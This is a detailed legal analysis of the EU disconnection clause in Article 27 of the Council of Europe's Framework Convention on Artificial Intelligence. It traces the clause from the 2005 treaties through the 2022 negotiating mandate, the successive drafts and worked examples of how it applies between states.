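# The EU disconnection clause in the Council of Europe AI Convention

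## What a disconnection clause is, and the 2005 treaties that set the pattern

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the Convention, or CETS 225 after its number in the Council of Europe Treaty Series) is an international treaty that commits the states that join it to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 27 governs how the Convention relates to other agreements. Under Article 27(2), EU members that have joined the Convention apply EU rules on its subject among themselves, so long as they respect the Convention's object and purpose (its basic aim) and apply it in full towards its other parties.

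International lawyers call this kind of provision a disconnection clause. States have included such clauses in Council of Europe treaties since the late 1980s, according to *Use of a 'disconnection clause' in the second additional protocol*, a Council of Europe paper about its cybercrime treaty. The AI Convention's clause closely follows a 2005 version.

Several of the bodies involved have confusingly similar names. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation in Strasbourg. Its 46 member states include all 27 EU members and 19 others, among them the United Kingdom, Turkey and Ukraine. It drafts treaties, which bind only those who choose to join them. The EU is a separate organisation, and its laws bind its members whether or not they voted for them. The Council of the EU is the EU institution where ministers of the 27 governments pass legislation and authorise treaty talks.

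The Convention took shape over the same years as the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence.

| | The Convention (Council of Europe) | The AI Act (EU) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | A preparatory committee proposes elements for a treaty (December) | The European Commission proposes the Act (April) |
| 2022 | The Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) begins work (April) | The Council of the EU settles its position (December) |
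| 2023 | The CAI works through successive drafts | Parliament and Council reach a political deal (December) |
| March 2024 | The CAI finishes the text (14 March) | The European Parliament approves the Act (13 March) |
| May 2024 | The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers adopts the Convention (17 May) | The Council of the EU adopts the Act (21 May) |
| Later in 2024 | The Convention opens for signature and the EU signs (5 September) | The Act enters into force (1 August) |

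A state or the EU becomes a Party to a treaty when it gives its final consent to be bound, not when it signs. States usually do this by ratification, and the EU's equivalent is called conclusion. This step can come years after signing. The EU signed the Council of Europe's 2005 treaty on preventing terrorism on 22 October 2015 (European Commission, 2026) but did not give its final consent until 2018. Until then, the EU states that had ratified the treaty were Parties, but the EU was not.

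### One state, two sets of rules

Suppose one EU state asks another to hand over a suspected recruiter of terrorists. Under the Council of Europe Convention on the Prevention of Terrorism (2005, CETS 196), a Party may not refuse extradition on the ground that the offence was political. But Article 20 lets a Party opt out of this rule by entering a reservation when it signs or ratifies the treaty, and then decide case by case whether to refuse on that ground. If it refuses, it must put the case before its own prosecutors. EU states also have their own system, the European arrest warrant, which dates from 2002 and has no general exception for political offences. So if the second state has made the reservation, the treaty allows a refusal where EU law requires surrender, and the two states need to know which rule applies.

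Article 30 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets general rules for successive treaties on the same subject, but they do not suit the EU. If two states have joined both treaties, the earlier one applies between them only where it is compatible with the later one. If one state has joined both and the other only one, the treaty they share governs their relations. A state can therefore owe incompatible obligations to different partners. *Fragmentation of International Law* (2006), by the UN's International Law Commission, a body of jurists, says that such a state is bound to each partner separately and risks responsibility for whichever obligation it breaks.

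EU legislation is not itself a treaty, but it draws its force from the EU's founding treaties. If Article 30 extends to it, then between the two EU states a 2005 treaty would override a 2002 EU law wherever they clash. EU law requires the opposite result, since its rules are supposed to apply uniformly in all member states. The AI Act and the Convention were adopted four days apart, so a test based on dates looks close to arbitrary for them. The International Law Commission thought the later-in-time rule was strongest for treaties that belong to the same institutional family, and wanted states bound by treaties from different families to reconcile their obligations as far as possible.

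Article 30(2) lets negotiators settle in advance which treaty takes priority. If a treaty specifies that it is subject to another treaty, the other one prevails, regardless of which came first.

States that want special rules among themselves can also agree on them after a treaty exists. Article 41 of the Vienna Convention (FCDO, 1980) lets two or more Parties modify a treaty as between themselves alone if the treaty provides for it. If the treaty is silent, they may still do so as long as the change leaves the other Parties' rights and duties untouched and does not depart from a provision on which the treaty's object and purpose depends. They must notify the other Parties of the planned change, unless the treaty both provides for such changes and waives notice.

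### The clause in the terrorism treaty

The Council of Europe adopted three treaties on 3 May 2005, in time for a summit in Warsaw. One dealt with terrorism, one with human trafficking, and one with money laundering and terrorist financing. The EU presidency had proposed a disconnection clause for all three, and the negotiators used the same wording for the clause in each. A 2007 treaty on the sexual exploitation of children repeated that wording. In the terrorism treaty (CETS 196), the clause is Article 26(3), and nearly every phrase in it has a separate function.

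The clause applies to EU members "in their mutual relations". It covers a French request to Germany, but not requests between Germany and Turkey. The fullest official analysis, the Council of Europe's *Report on the consequences of the so-called "disconnection clause" in international law*, stresses that the clause does not cover an EU state's relations with individuals either. The Committee of Legal Advisers on Public International Law (CAHDI) adopted the report in October 2008.

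Between EU members, EU rules displace the treaty only to the extent that they govern "the particular subject concerned" and are "applicable to the specific case". If the EU has not legislated on a point, the treaty governs it between France and Germany as it would between any two Parties. The clause's reach therefore depends on EU law at the time, and it grows whenever the EU legislates, without any further step. Filipek's *Disconnection clauses in the Council of Europe conventions* describes clauses of this type as general, usually unconditional and automatic.

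Under the clause, EU rules apply "without prejudice to the object and purpose" of the treaty. Earlier versions of the clause lacked these words. The Council of Europe's legal advisers read them to mean that if EU members applied among themselves an EU rule that fell below the treaty's standards, this "could well be regarded" as a breach. They took the same view of any attempt to use the clause to avoid the treaty's monitoring system.

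The closing words preserve the treaty's "full application with other Parties". A Party outside the EU can therefore hold Germany to every article of CETS 196, and Germany cannot cite EU law as a reason not to comply.

Article 26(2), the paragraph just before the disconnection clause, lets any group of Parties apply other agreements on the same matters among themselves, provided that they stay consistent with the treaty's objectives and principles. EU members could arguably have relied on that paragraph, but it only permits them to apply EU rules among themselves. The disconnection clause, Article 26(3), requires them to do so, even if a member state would prefer the treaty's rule, as in the extradition example.

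Disconnection clauses can be much narrower than this. The Lugano Convention, which decides which country's courts hear cross-border civil cases, has one that covers a single numbered EU regulation. Member states apply that regulation among themselves instead of the new convention, according to the EU's Court of Justice in an extract that the Council of Europe circulated. A foreign government can look that regulation up. The 2005 clause refers to "Community and European Union rules" in general, and much of the criticism starts from that broad wording.

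### The objections and the EU's reply

The Council of Europe's own secretariat commented on the EU presidency's proposal before the 2005 treaties were final, and EU members agreed that they should clarify why they needed the clause and how far it went. On 3 May 2005, the day of adoption, the European Community and its member states issued a joint declaration. (The Community was the part of the EU that could then join treaties. Since December 2009, references to it mean the EU.)

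They argued that member states have transferred some of their powers to the Community and, within those fields, can no longer deal with one another as independent treaty partners. They said the clause reflects this and does not aim to reduce a non-EU Party's rights or add to its obligations. They added that the Community and its members are bound towards such Parties like anyone else, and will carry out the treaty through EU legislation if necessary.

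The Explanatory Report, the commentary issued with the treaty, classes this declaration as part of the treaty's "context" under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention (Council of Europe, 2005). That status gives the declaration weight in interpreting the clause but does not make it a separate set of obligations, and the Explanatory Report is not itself an authoritative interpretation. The Community also offered to explain how powers were divided between it and its members, but only for transparency and only if this created no new duties for it.

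The declaration also differs slightly from the clause. It applies disconnection to the parts of the treaty that fall within EU competence (the EU's power to act), whereas the clause requires an applicable EU rule. Where the EU has the power to act but has not used it, the clause leaves the treaty in force between EU members, but the declaration could be read as barring them from invoking it.

Members of the International Law Commission were meanwhile divided over such clauses in general, as shown in a 2005 exchange that the Council of Europe's legal advisers reproduce. Some members thought the spread of the clauses was a significant negative development, and one view was that they might even be illegal because they contradicted basic principles of treaty law. Others replied that every Party had agreed to the clause, and that it was hard to see on what basis states could be forbidden to do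 so. Both sides accepted that the clauses might sometimes make a treaty less coherent.

The consent argument is strong, and I think decisive on validity, but a study that the jurist Martti Koskenniemi finalised for the Commission in 2006 identified its weak point.

A state can consent only to what it knows about, and EU rules are complex and change without the other Parties' agreement or even their knowledge. Koskenniemi's study therefore treated the clause in two stages. At first it is an ordinary priority rule under Article 30(2), covered by everyone's consent. Once the EU amends the rules behind it, those rules begin to resemble a new treaty between only some of the Parties. Article 41 then applies, so the rules must not harm the other Parties' rights or depart from the convention's object and purpose. On this reasoning, the object-and-purpose limit applies even to clauses that do not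 mention it.

Koskenniemi's study also addressed the complaint that disconnection clauses are unequal, because only some Parties can use them and the rest may see a double standard. He answered that side agreements between some Parties have always had this feature, and that a smaller group may use its own rules to go further than the treaty does. The real concern is whether the substituted rules conform to the treaty. In its conclusions, the International Law Commission advised states to make such clauses as clear and specific as possible, to direct them at particular provisions and, where appropriate, to link them to a means of settling disputes. The 2005 clause is not directed at particular provisions of the treaty.

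The Council of Europe's legal advisers agreed with the EU that the existing clauses were legally valid, and found that they could not change EU states' obligations to other Parties. The advisers were closer to the critics on clarity. An outsider who cannot identify the applicable EU rules cannot check whether they respect the treaty's object and purpose, and the 2005 clause does not require anyone to notify those rules. The EU told the advisers that it was willing to be fully transparent and to provide updates, which is helpful but is not a treaty obligation.

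The advisers observed that many obligations in standard-setting treaties, especially human rights treaties, do not operate between states. Each Party carries them out at home, for the people under its jurisdiction, so there are few "mutual relations" to disconnect. For such obligations, the advisers thought, the clause merely lets the EU and its members decide whether to implement them through national or EU legislation. That legislation must still conform to the treaty, and if it does not, the member states may be in breach.

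The advisers also pointed to an alternative used in several UN treaties, including the one on the law of the sea. An organisation such as the EU joins these treaties in its own right and declares which of their subjects fall within its powers. Such treaties usually contain no disconnection clause. The advisers concluded that the need for one "may fall away" where the Community joins alongside its member states. In the AI negotiations, the EU sought both a disconnection clause and the ability to join in its own right.

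## The 2022 negotiating mandate and the dispute over EU competence

Under Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), the European Commission, the EU's executive, recommends opening treaty negotiations on the EU's behalf, and the Council of the EU (the Council) decides whether to authorise them. The Council can attach negotiating directives, which are instructions on what to seek. The Commission made its recommendation for the AI Convention on 18 August 2022, when the AI Act was still a proposal and neither the Council nor the European Parliament had settled its position on it.

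### Two texts on the same subject

On 30 June 2022, the CAI's chair had already proposed a first version of the convention, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Much of it overlapped with the AI Act proposal. Both texts applied to public bodies and private companies, and both tied obligations to levels of risk. The chair's draft used the categories "significant" and "unacceptable" risk, to be identified by a method that the CAI had yet to write. The Commission's scale for the AI Act ran from minimal to unacceptable risk.

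The chair and the Commission proposed to ban different practices. The chair proposed to ban public authorities from using biometrics, such as face or voice data, to identify people, sort them into categories or infer their emotions. The Commission's AI Act proposal would have banned real-time biometric identification by police in public places, with exceptions. For emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, it mainly required that people be told they were exposed to such systems. The Commission's ban on social scoring covered public authorities, while the chair's covered anyone who scored people to decide their access to essential services.

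If the treaty had included the chair's bans, EU states that joined would have been obliged to every other Party to apply them while the EU legislature was still debating whether to adopt them. The legislature would then have had to copy the treaty or leave member states with conflicting duties. In its *Recommendation for a Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022), the Commission wanted the talks not to undermine "the consistency and uniformity of the EU rules for AI".

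Timing also mattered because nobody could negotiate for the EU until the Council of the EU gave the Commission a mandate, although all 27 EU states could take part as members of the Council of Europe. The CAI planned to discuss the zero draft in Strasbourg on 21–23 September and again on 23–25 November 2022, and its deadline for a full draft was November 2023.

### What makes a competence exclusive

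The Commission argued that the treaty fell within the EU's exclusive competence, which would prevent member states from concluding it themselves unless the EU empowered them to. If competence were shared, they could still act as long as the EU had not done so.

Article 3(2) TFEU gives the EU exclusive competence over a treaty in three situations, including the one at issue here, where concluding the treaty "may affect common rules or alter their scope". This rule comes from the 1971 ERTA judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, which concerned a road transport agreement. The Court held that once the EU has adopted common rules, member states can no longer take on obligations towards outside countries that affect those rules, whether they act alone or together.

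The EU can have exclusive competence over a treaty even if its own rules do not cover exactly the same ground. It can be enough that they already cover the area "to a large extent", though the Court also considers what the rules require, how they work and how EU law is likely to develop, as far as this is foreseeable at the time. The Commission could therefore rely on the AI Act while it was still a bill. It also pointed to laws already in force on product safety, services, data protection and discrimination.

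Still, the bill was awkward to rely on. In August 2022 it was easy to foresee that the EU would pass an AI law, but much harder to foresee its contents. This uncertainty was the reason for wanting a mandate.

The Court has recognised an exception where both the treaty and the EU rules set only minimum standards, since a state can then comply with both by following the stricter one. The zero draft set only minimum standards, because Article 10 let Parties give wider protection. But the Commission described the AI Act proposal as preventing member states from adding further restrictions unless the Act explicitly allowed them. The exception would therefore not have applied, and a treaty ban that went beyond the Act could have required a member state to do something that EU law forbade.

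### From the recommendation to the Council's decision

The Council gave the file to its working party on telecommunications, where national officials discussed it in September and sent in written comments. The Czech Republic, which held the Council's rotating presidency, then circulated two compromise versions on 7 October in the *Draft Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022). Both versions added two things to the Commission's proposal, a limit on the Commission's mandate to matters of exclusive competence and a citation of Article 114 TFEU, the EU's power to harmonise national laws for the single market.

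Options A and B differed on national security. Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, the other founding treaty, national security is the sole responsibility of each member state. The zero draft exempted only national defence, so it would have reached AI used by, say, a domestic intelligence service. The Presidency noted that the AI Act excluded national security. (The Commission's recommendation mentioned an exclusion only for exclusively military systems, so the Presidency was probably thinking of the Council's own amendments to the bill.)

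| | Option A | Option B | Decision of 21 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | Recital: sole responsibility of each member state | No such recital | Recital, as in Option A |
| Consistency with the AI Act (directive 12) | No mention of scope | Extends to the scope of the Convention | Directives are in a separate addendum |
| Working arrangements | Close cooperation where competence is partly national | Member states support the Commission | As in Option A |

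Both options protected member states' control over national security. Under Option B, the EU would have tried to exclude national security from the Convention, so that the treaty's scope matched the AI Act's. Under Option A, the Convention could cover national security, but the member states would keep responsibility for it and the EU would not ask for the two scopes to match.

The choice mattered for the disconnection clause because a clause on the 2005 model has no effect where the EU has no rule of its own. If the Convention covered national security and the AI Act did not, the Convention would generally govern that field even between EU states.

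The working party finished its examination on 27 October, when the Presidency presented a final compromise, according to the Council's note *Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022). Ministers adopted *Council Decision (EU) 2022/2349* (2022) on 21 November, two days before the CAI's next planned session. On national security, they followed Option A and kept the qualification, found in both drafts, that member states define their essential security interests but that doing so does not exempt them from complying with EU law.

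### The instructions to the negotiators

The Council placed the adopted directives in an addendum, document 14173/22 ADD 1. The wording discussed here comes from the October draft, which the Presidency revised once more before adoption. The Commission's version, the *Annex to the Recommendation for a Council Decision* (2022), had 24 points. The October draft had 30, and the six new points covered procedure, mostly how the Commission should consult national officials and report back to them.

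Two directives concerned the proposed AI Act. Directive 6 called for a treaty compatible with the Act, "taking into account future developments in the legislative process". Directive 12 applied the same requirement to the treaty's individual provisions. The Presidency tightened the Commission's text to require that these provisions be fully consistent with the Act's objectives as well as its rules. Because the Act was still being negotiated, each amendment in Brussels could change the position the negotiators had to defend in Strasbourg.

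Directive 22, worded identically in both versions, called for a disconnection clause allowing EU states, "in their mutual relations, to continue to apply EU law" on matters within the treaty's scope. This was looser than the 2005 clause, which is mandatory for EU states and includes safeguards for the treaty and its other Parties. Directive 23 partly made up for this by calling for final provisions modelled, where possible, on other Council of Europe treaties. According to the Commission, the zero draft already provided for such a clause, so the EU was defending an existing proposal.

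Directive 24 asked that the EU be able to become a Party. This aim overlaps with the other two, compatibility with the AI Act and a disconnection clause, but none makes the others redundant. Compatibility would spare EU states a conflict between their duties to non-EU Parties and those under EU law. If the negotiators did not achieve it, the disconnection clause would at least ensure that the Act still applied among EU states, in whatever form the legislature finally passed it. If the EU joined, it would be directly accountable to the other Parties in the fields where its member states could no longer make treaties.

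The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), an independent institution that advises on EU measures affecting privacy, issued *Opinion 20/2022 on the Recommendation for a Council Decision* on 13 October 2022. It supported opening the talks and accepted that the treaty should be consistent with the AI Act. But it noted that the Commission's first general objective began with compatibility with single market law, and called this a "market-centric approach". Because the Council of Europe's task was to protect human rights, the EDPS wanted the rights of people affected by AI to rank higher among the objectives.

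The EDPS also saw the treaty as a chance to add what the AI Act proposal lacked. It had earlier criticised the proposal for a "blind spot": it did not mention the individuals affected by AI. The treaty's zero draft defined these people and gave them procedural rights. The EDPS asked for a negotiating directive on minimum safeguards for them and another on compliance with existing data protection law. It also strongly recommended that the negotiators seek bans on AI posing unacceptable risks. Its list of such uses was longer than the Commission's and included social scoring by private companies and any automated recognition of human features in publicly accessible spaces.

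The Commission wanted to stop the treaty from settling questions that the EU legislature had not yet decided, while the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) hoped it would settle some of them in favour of stronger protection. The EDPS made no recommendation on the disconnection clause, although a broad clause could limit how much of that extra protection applied between EU states.

### The Commission's objections to its own mandate

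The Commission welcomed the speed of the Council's work but called two features of its decision "legally incorrect". It made this objection in a statement circulated on 16 November as an addendum to the *Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022).

One point of dispute was the reference to Article 114. The Commission argued that a decision to open talks only permits it to start negotiating and does not settle which EU power the treaty will rest on, because that depends on the treaty's eventual content. The Council's choice also could not restrict what the other side proposed. This seems a fair point about a text as unsettled as the zero draft, and the EU had to return to the question of legal basis when it signed and concluded the treaty.

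The Council also limited the mandate to the EU's exclusive competence, while the Commission wanted it to cover all the EU's powers, including those shared with member states. Under the Council's text, the Commission would have no authority to negotiate on subjects where the EU could act but had adopted no rules that the treaty might affect. The EU's position on those subjects would depend on 27 governments agreeing. The Commission warned that this could make the EU less effective internationally.

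The Commission added that the limit might make no difference in practice, because under the zero draft "the entire convention may fall within exclusive Union competence". The Council had come close to accepting this. The recitals to its decision agreed that the treaty overlapped "to a large extent" with the AI Act proposal and might affect EU rules, which is the language of Article 3(2). National security is the difficulty for the Commission's view, because if the AI Act excluded it and the treaty did not, the treaty could affect few common rules in that field.

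The Commission and the Council had disputed a similar mandate before. In 2011 the Commission asked to negotiate a Council of Europe treaty on the rights of broadcasters. The Council and the member states' governments jointly adopted a split mandate instead. The Commission would speak where the EU had competence and had adopted rules, and the Council's presidency would speak for the member states on the rest. The Commission sued, and five governments intervened on the Council's side. The Court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, recommended annulling the mandate, according to IPKat's *CJEU says that EU has external competence to negotiate international agreements* (2014).

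In Case C-114/12, *European Commission v Council of the European Union* (2014), the Court agreed with the Commission that the split mandate breached Article 3(2). EU rules already covered most of the subject and the talks might affect those rules, so the EU alone could conduct the whole negotiation. The Court relied on a recommendation, a memorandum and a report, before a treaty text had been agreed. Ramalho (2014), in *It takes one to tango*, read the judgment as making the "mere possibility" of an effect on EU law enough to exclude the member states.

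That precedent strengthened the Commission's claim that the EU alone should negotiate the whole AI treaty, but it does not show that the 2022 mandate was unlawful. The 2011 decision was flawed because it divided a subject that fell entirely within the EU's exclusive competence. In 2022 the Council acted alone and gave its presidency no separate mandate to speak for the member states' governments. If the whole treaty fell within exclusive competence, a mandate for "matters falling within the exclusive competence of the Union" covered all of it. The Council did leave open the possibility of member states taking part in the talks and joining the treaty themselves. The Commission reserved all its rights.

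### Whether a disconnection clause removes the effect on EU rules

An obvious objection to the Commission's reasoning is that, if a disconnection clause works, member states might seem free to make the treaty themselves. Exclusive EU competence here depends on the treaty affecting EU rules, and the clause is supposed to leave those rules in place.

The German, Greek and Finnish governments made a version of this argument to the Court of Justice in Opinion 1/03, which concerned the Lugano Convention on cross-border civil cases. They said that a disconnection clause was decisive in preventing a treaty from affecting EU rules. The Commission saw such a clause as a sign that a treaty did affect those rules, since otherwise nobody would need one.

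The Court's view was much closer to the Commission's. It held that a disconnection clause does not guarantee that EU rules are unaffected and "may provide an indication" that they are affected. The clause does not settle the question, so the EU has to compare the treaty with its own rules before concluding it. The Court made that comparison for the Lugano Convention and found that the Community's competence was exclusive, as it announced in the press release *The European Community has exclusive competence to conclude the new Lugano Convention* (2006).

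The Lugano case shows how a treaty can affect EU rules despite a disconnection clause. Suppose a dispute over the ownership of land in Switzerland has a defendant who lives in France. Under the EU regulation alone, the case would go to the French courts because of where the defendant lives. Under the Lugano treaty, it goes to the Swiss courts, because the treaty copied the regulation's rule that land disputes go to the courts where the land is and extended it to countries outside the EU. The disconnection clause did not prevent this, because it did not apply to such cases.

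In a 2006 case note summarised on the website Conflict of Laws, the Freiburg jurist Schroeter criticised the reasoning, arguing that the Court had failed to show that the regulation would be affected and had misunderstood the legal relevance of disconnection clauses. The Court noted that a disconnection clause in a treaty about jurisdiction differs from the classic type, which aims to have EU law applied wherever possible. The AI treaty's clause is of the classic type, so the details of Lugano do not apply directly to it.

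Even a disconnection clause that worked perfectly between member states would not have kept the treaty from affecting how the AI Act operated inside the EU. The zero draft's ban on inferring emotions shows why. If France had joined a treaty containing that ban, the clause could have released it from its obligation to Germany, but not from its obligation to non-EU parties such as Turkey or the United Kingdom. To meet that obligation, France would have had to stop its own police from using such systems on people in France. The AI Act was going to regulate the same police and the same systems.

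## Article 27: its drafts, its final text and how it works

The disconnection clause first appeared as Article 19(2) of the zero draft of June 2022. It followed the 2005 wording so closely that it still mentioned "Community" rules, although the EU had replaced the European Community more than twelve years earlier. The draft kept both safeguards of the 2005 clause (respect for the treaty's object and purpose, and the treaty's full application towards other Parties). It also kept the condition that an EU rule govern the particular subject and apply to the specific case.

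In January 2023 the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) moved the clause to Article 30 without changing its wording. By July the clause was a single sentence, Article 26 of the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which required EU states to apply EU rules in their relations with each other and contained neither safeguard. An asterisk in that draft marked provisions that the CAI had not yet discussed. Article 26 had no asterisk, so the negotiators had provisionally agreed to it.

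| Version | Clause | EU rules that apply between EU states | Both safeguards? | Bar on disputes within the EU? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Article 19(2) | Those that govern the subject and apply to the specific case | Yes | No |
| January 2023 | Article 30(2) | As in June 2022 | Yes | No |
| July 2023 | Article 26 | Those governing matters within the Convention's scope | No | Yes, in brackets |
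| December 2023 | Article 27, in brackets | As in July 2023 | No | Yes, in brackets |
| March 2024 | Article 27(2) | As in July 2023, and also for other Parties bound by them | Yes | No |
| Final text, May 2024 | Article 27(2) | As in March 2024 | Yes | No |

The draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published on 18 December put the whole article in square brackets, which usually means that negotiators have not settled a text. The Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), which the CAI finished in March, restored the safeguards and added a closing sentence that extended the clause to other Parties bound by EU rules. Only minor wording changed between March and the final text.

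The drafters never restored the "specific case" condition, and its absence could matter. The Lund University jurist Stoyanova (2025) notes in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the AI Act's provisions start to apply at different times. If the EU has adopted a provision that does not apply yet, the Convention would apply between France and Germany in the meantime under the 2005 wording. Under the final wording, a government could argue that the provision already governs the matter. It could also argue that the Act governs AI uses on which it deliberately imposes few duties. The narrower reading seems better, because states can hardly "apply" a rule that is not yet in force for the case in hand, but the deleted words would have settled the question.

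The public record does not explain why the safeguards were removed and later restored. The CAI's drafting group met in confidence, and Stoyanova found that the published papers of the plenary sessions give no insight into individual states' positions. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, published by the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi), a Berlin think tank, reports that the European Commission and the United States dominated the talks. Their dominance does not show whether either of them pressed for the removal or the restoration.

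### The bar on disputes within the EU

The July 2023 draft also limited how the EU and its members could use the treaty's dispute procedure, which at that stage allowed arbitration or a case before the International Court of Justice if the states concerned agreed. A bracketed paragraph barred the EU and its members from using the procedure against each other, and barred member states from using it for disputes among themselves about EU law. The Council of Europe's December draft dropped the references to arbitration and the International Court but kept the bar. By March the bar was gone too, again without a published reason.

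Dropping it probably changed little, because Article 344 TFEU already forbids member states to take disputes about the EU treaties to any outside forum. In 2006 the EU's Court of Justice held that Ireland had broken EU law by starting arbitration under the UN law of the sea convention against the United Kingdom, then a member state, over a nuclear plant. Article 29 of the AI Convention also leaves less room for such a conflict, because Parties must agree on any procedure before using it. They are to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, including through the Conference of the Parties, the body in which they meet to follow up the treaty.

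### What the two paragraphs mean

The Council of the European Union reproduced the final text in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024). Article 27(1) covers agreements that two or more Parties have "already concluded" on the Convention's subject, and other relations they have established on it. Those Parties are "entitled to apply" these agreements and relations if they do so consistently with the Convention's object and purpose.

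The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) counts international trade agreements among the earlier treaties that this paragraph covers. It adds that Parties cannot have obligations that would defeat the Convention's object and purpose. The zero draft also covered agreements that Parties might make in future, but the final text does not, so two Parties that want a new side agreement have to rely on the general law of treaties.

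Article 27(2) has no cut-off date, so it covers the AI Act, later amendments to it and any AI law that the EU passes in future. A rule limited to earlier agreements would have suited the Act badly, because the Act came slightly after the Convention.

The second paragraph also differs from the first because it is compulsory, like the 2005 clause. Under it, EU states "shall" apply EU rules. However, the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report states that the paragraph "permits" them to do so. The treaty's wording takes precedence because the report is not binding. The difference is small within the EU, since member states must already apply EU law.

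The Explanatory Report describes the "mutual relations" of EU states as "internal relations" and includes relations between member states and EU institutions, bodies, offices and agencies. On this reading, the clause would also cover an exchange between Germany and Europol, the EU's police agency, about an AI system they share. The Report goes further than the treaty text, which refers only to Parties that are EU members.

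The Explanatory Report shows that the drafters understood "European Union rules" broadly, to include laws, regulations, administrative provisions, principles, procedures and court decisions. A government outside the EU that wants to know what applies between France and Germany must therefore follow data protection law and EU court judgments as well as the AI Act. Article 27 does not require anyone to notify it of those rules, so critics' complaint that the 2005 clause lacked transparency applies here too.

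The last sentence of Article 27(2) has no counterpart in the 2005 clause. It applies the same arrangement to other Parties "to the extent that they are bound by such rules". According to the Explanatory Report, these Parties are countries that take part in the EU's internal market or receive internal market treatment. The most likely examples are Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which belong to that market through the European Economic Area (EEA).

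### An example: a benefits agency and its foreign supplier

Suppose a public agency uses an AI system, built by a company in another country, to help decide who qualifies for welfare benefits. Suppose also that all the states involved are Parties, although it is uncertain whether EU members will join in their own right. Norway and the United Kingdom signed on 5 September 2024, according to the European Commission (2025).

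The agency's state must apply the Convention to its public authorities. For systems that can significantly affect human rights, it must have measures to document relevant information, give claimants enough of it to contest a decision, and let them complain to an authority. The supplier's state must address the risks that private companies create, but it can choose between applying the Convention's principles to those companies and taking other appropriate measures.

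**France and Germany.** The agency is French and the supplier is German. If France thinks Germany supervises the supplier too loosely, the two states apply the AI Act, which classifies systems for deciding benefit claims as high-risk. France would pursue its complaint through EU channels.

**Sweden and Norway.** The agency is Swedish and the supplier is Norwegian. EU laws bind Norway only after a joint committee adds them to the EEA agreement. If the AI Act binds Norway, the two states are in the same position as France and Germany. If it does not, the Convention governs whatever the AI Act alone would have covered. Even then, both states would apply the EU's General Data Protection Regulation to claimants' personal data, because it has applied in Norway since 2018.

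The Norwegian company has to comply with the AI Act in either case if it sells the system in Sweden, because the Act covers foreign suppliers to the EU market. But Article 27(2) depends on the rules that bind Norway as a state, not those that bind its companies.

The wording leaves some doubt about Norway and Sweden. Article 27(2) preserves the Convention's full application with "other Parties", which could include Norway because it is not an EU member. On that reading, the last sentence would only affect relations among non-members, such as Norway and Iceland. That would defeat much of its purpose, which the Explanatory Report gives as reflecting shared internal market rules, so the reading that treats Norway like Sweden is more convincing.

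**Sweden and the United Kingdom.** The agency is still Swedish, but the supplier is now British. The Convention applies in full between the two states. If the British government complains that Sweden gives claimants no real way to contest decisions, Sweden cannot reply that the AI Act requires nothing more. Sweden can expect the United Kingdom to address the risks from the British company, but cannot insist on a particular method. The AI Act binds that company when it sells in Sweden, but it does not bind the United Kingdom.

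### What counts as "mutual relations"

A dispute between France and Germany is a strained example, because most of the Convention concerns what each Party does at home. Articles 4 to 20, on matters such as human rights, transparency, remedies and risk management, require "each Party" to act for the people affected. Fewer provisions clearly operate between states. These cover co-operation and information exchange, reporting to the Conference of the Parties, and dispute settlement.

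On a narrow reading, Article 27(2) therefore changes only how EU states co-operate and what they can demand of one another, and not, for example, what France owes a benefits claimant in France. In 2008, the Council of Europe's legal advisers read similar clauses in human rights treaties the same way. The AI Convention's Explanatory Report also supports this reading, since its account of internal relations covers states and EU bodies but does not mention individuals.

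On a broader reading, the AI Act would replace the Convention for everything that happens inside the EU. The best argument for this reading is that the clause would have very little effect on the narrow one. Another is that the Explanatory Report justifies the clause by the EU's integration in regulating AI, which is mainly a matter of domestic rules.

But the broader reading is hard to reconcile with the duty to apply the Convention in full towards other Parties. As with the zero draft's ban on inferring emotions, Sweden would have to meet its obligations to the United Kingdom domestically, for every claimant the benefits agency deals with.

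### Where the EU has no rule

In 2022, national security looked likely to be the main field that the Convention would cover but EU rules would not. In that case, the Convention would apply to national security even between EU states.

The final treaty removes most of that mismatch. Article 3(4) excludes national defence. Article 3(2) does not require a Party to apply the Convention to activities that protect its national security interests. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a French intelligence service uses such a system, the AI Act does not apply, and Germany cannot insist that France apply the Convention.

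Article 3(2) exempts national security activities on the "understanding" that they comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. Several options in the Council of Europe's December 2023 draft allowed the exemption only "if" the activities met such standards. The final wording is less clearly a condition, but it does not release France from the human rights treaties that already bind it.

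In ARTICLE 19's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators*, a coalition of civil society groups opposed a blanket exemption for national security. ARTICLE 19, a free expression organisation, compared the proposal to the exemption in the AI Act and warned that it left room for human rights abuses. A disconnection clause cannot fix this, because it only determines which of two sets of rules applies, and both allow the same exemption.

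### Whether people in the EU could get less protection

A disconnection clause raises the worry that EU states could agree on weaker rules and apply them among themselves. For example, the EU could amend the AI Act so that benefits agencies no longer have to document how they use AI, even though the Convention requires measures to document relevant information about systems that could significantly affect human rights. Articles 21 and 22 of the Convention protect rights, but neither would deal directly with this case.

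Article 21 prevents anyone from reading the Convention as a limit on rights under a Party's own laws or other international agreements. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report links this rule to the aim of providing the highest level of protection. A Swedish claimant would therefore keep the right to an effective remedy under the European Convention on Human Rights. But the documentation duty in this example comes from the AI Convention itself, so Article 21 does not preserve it.

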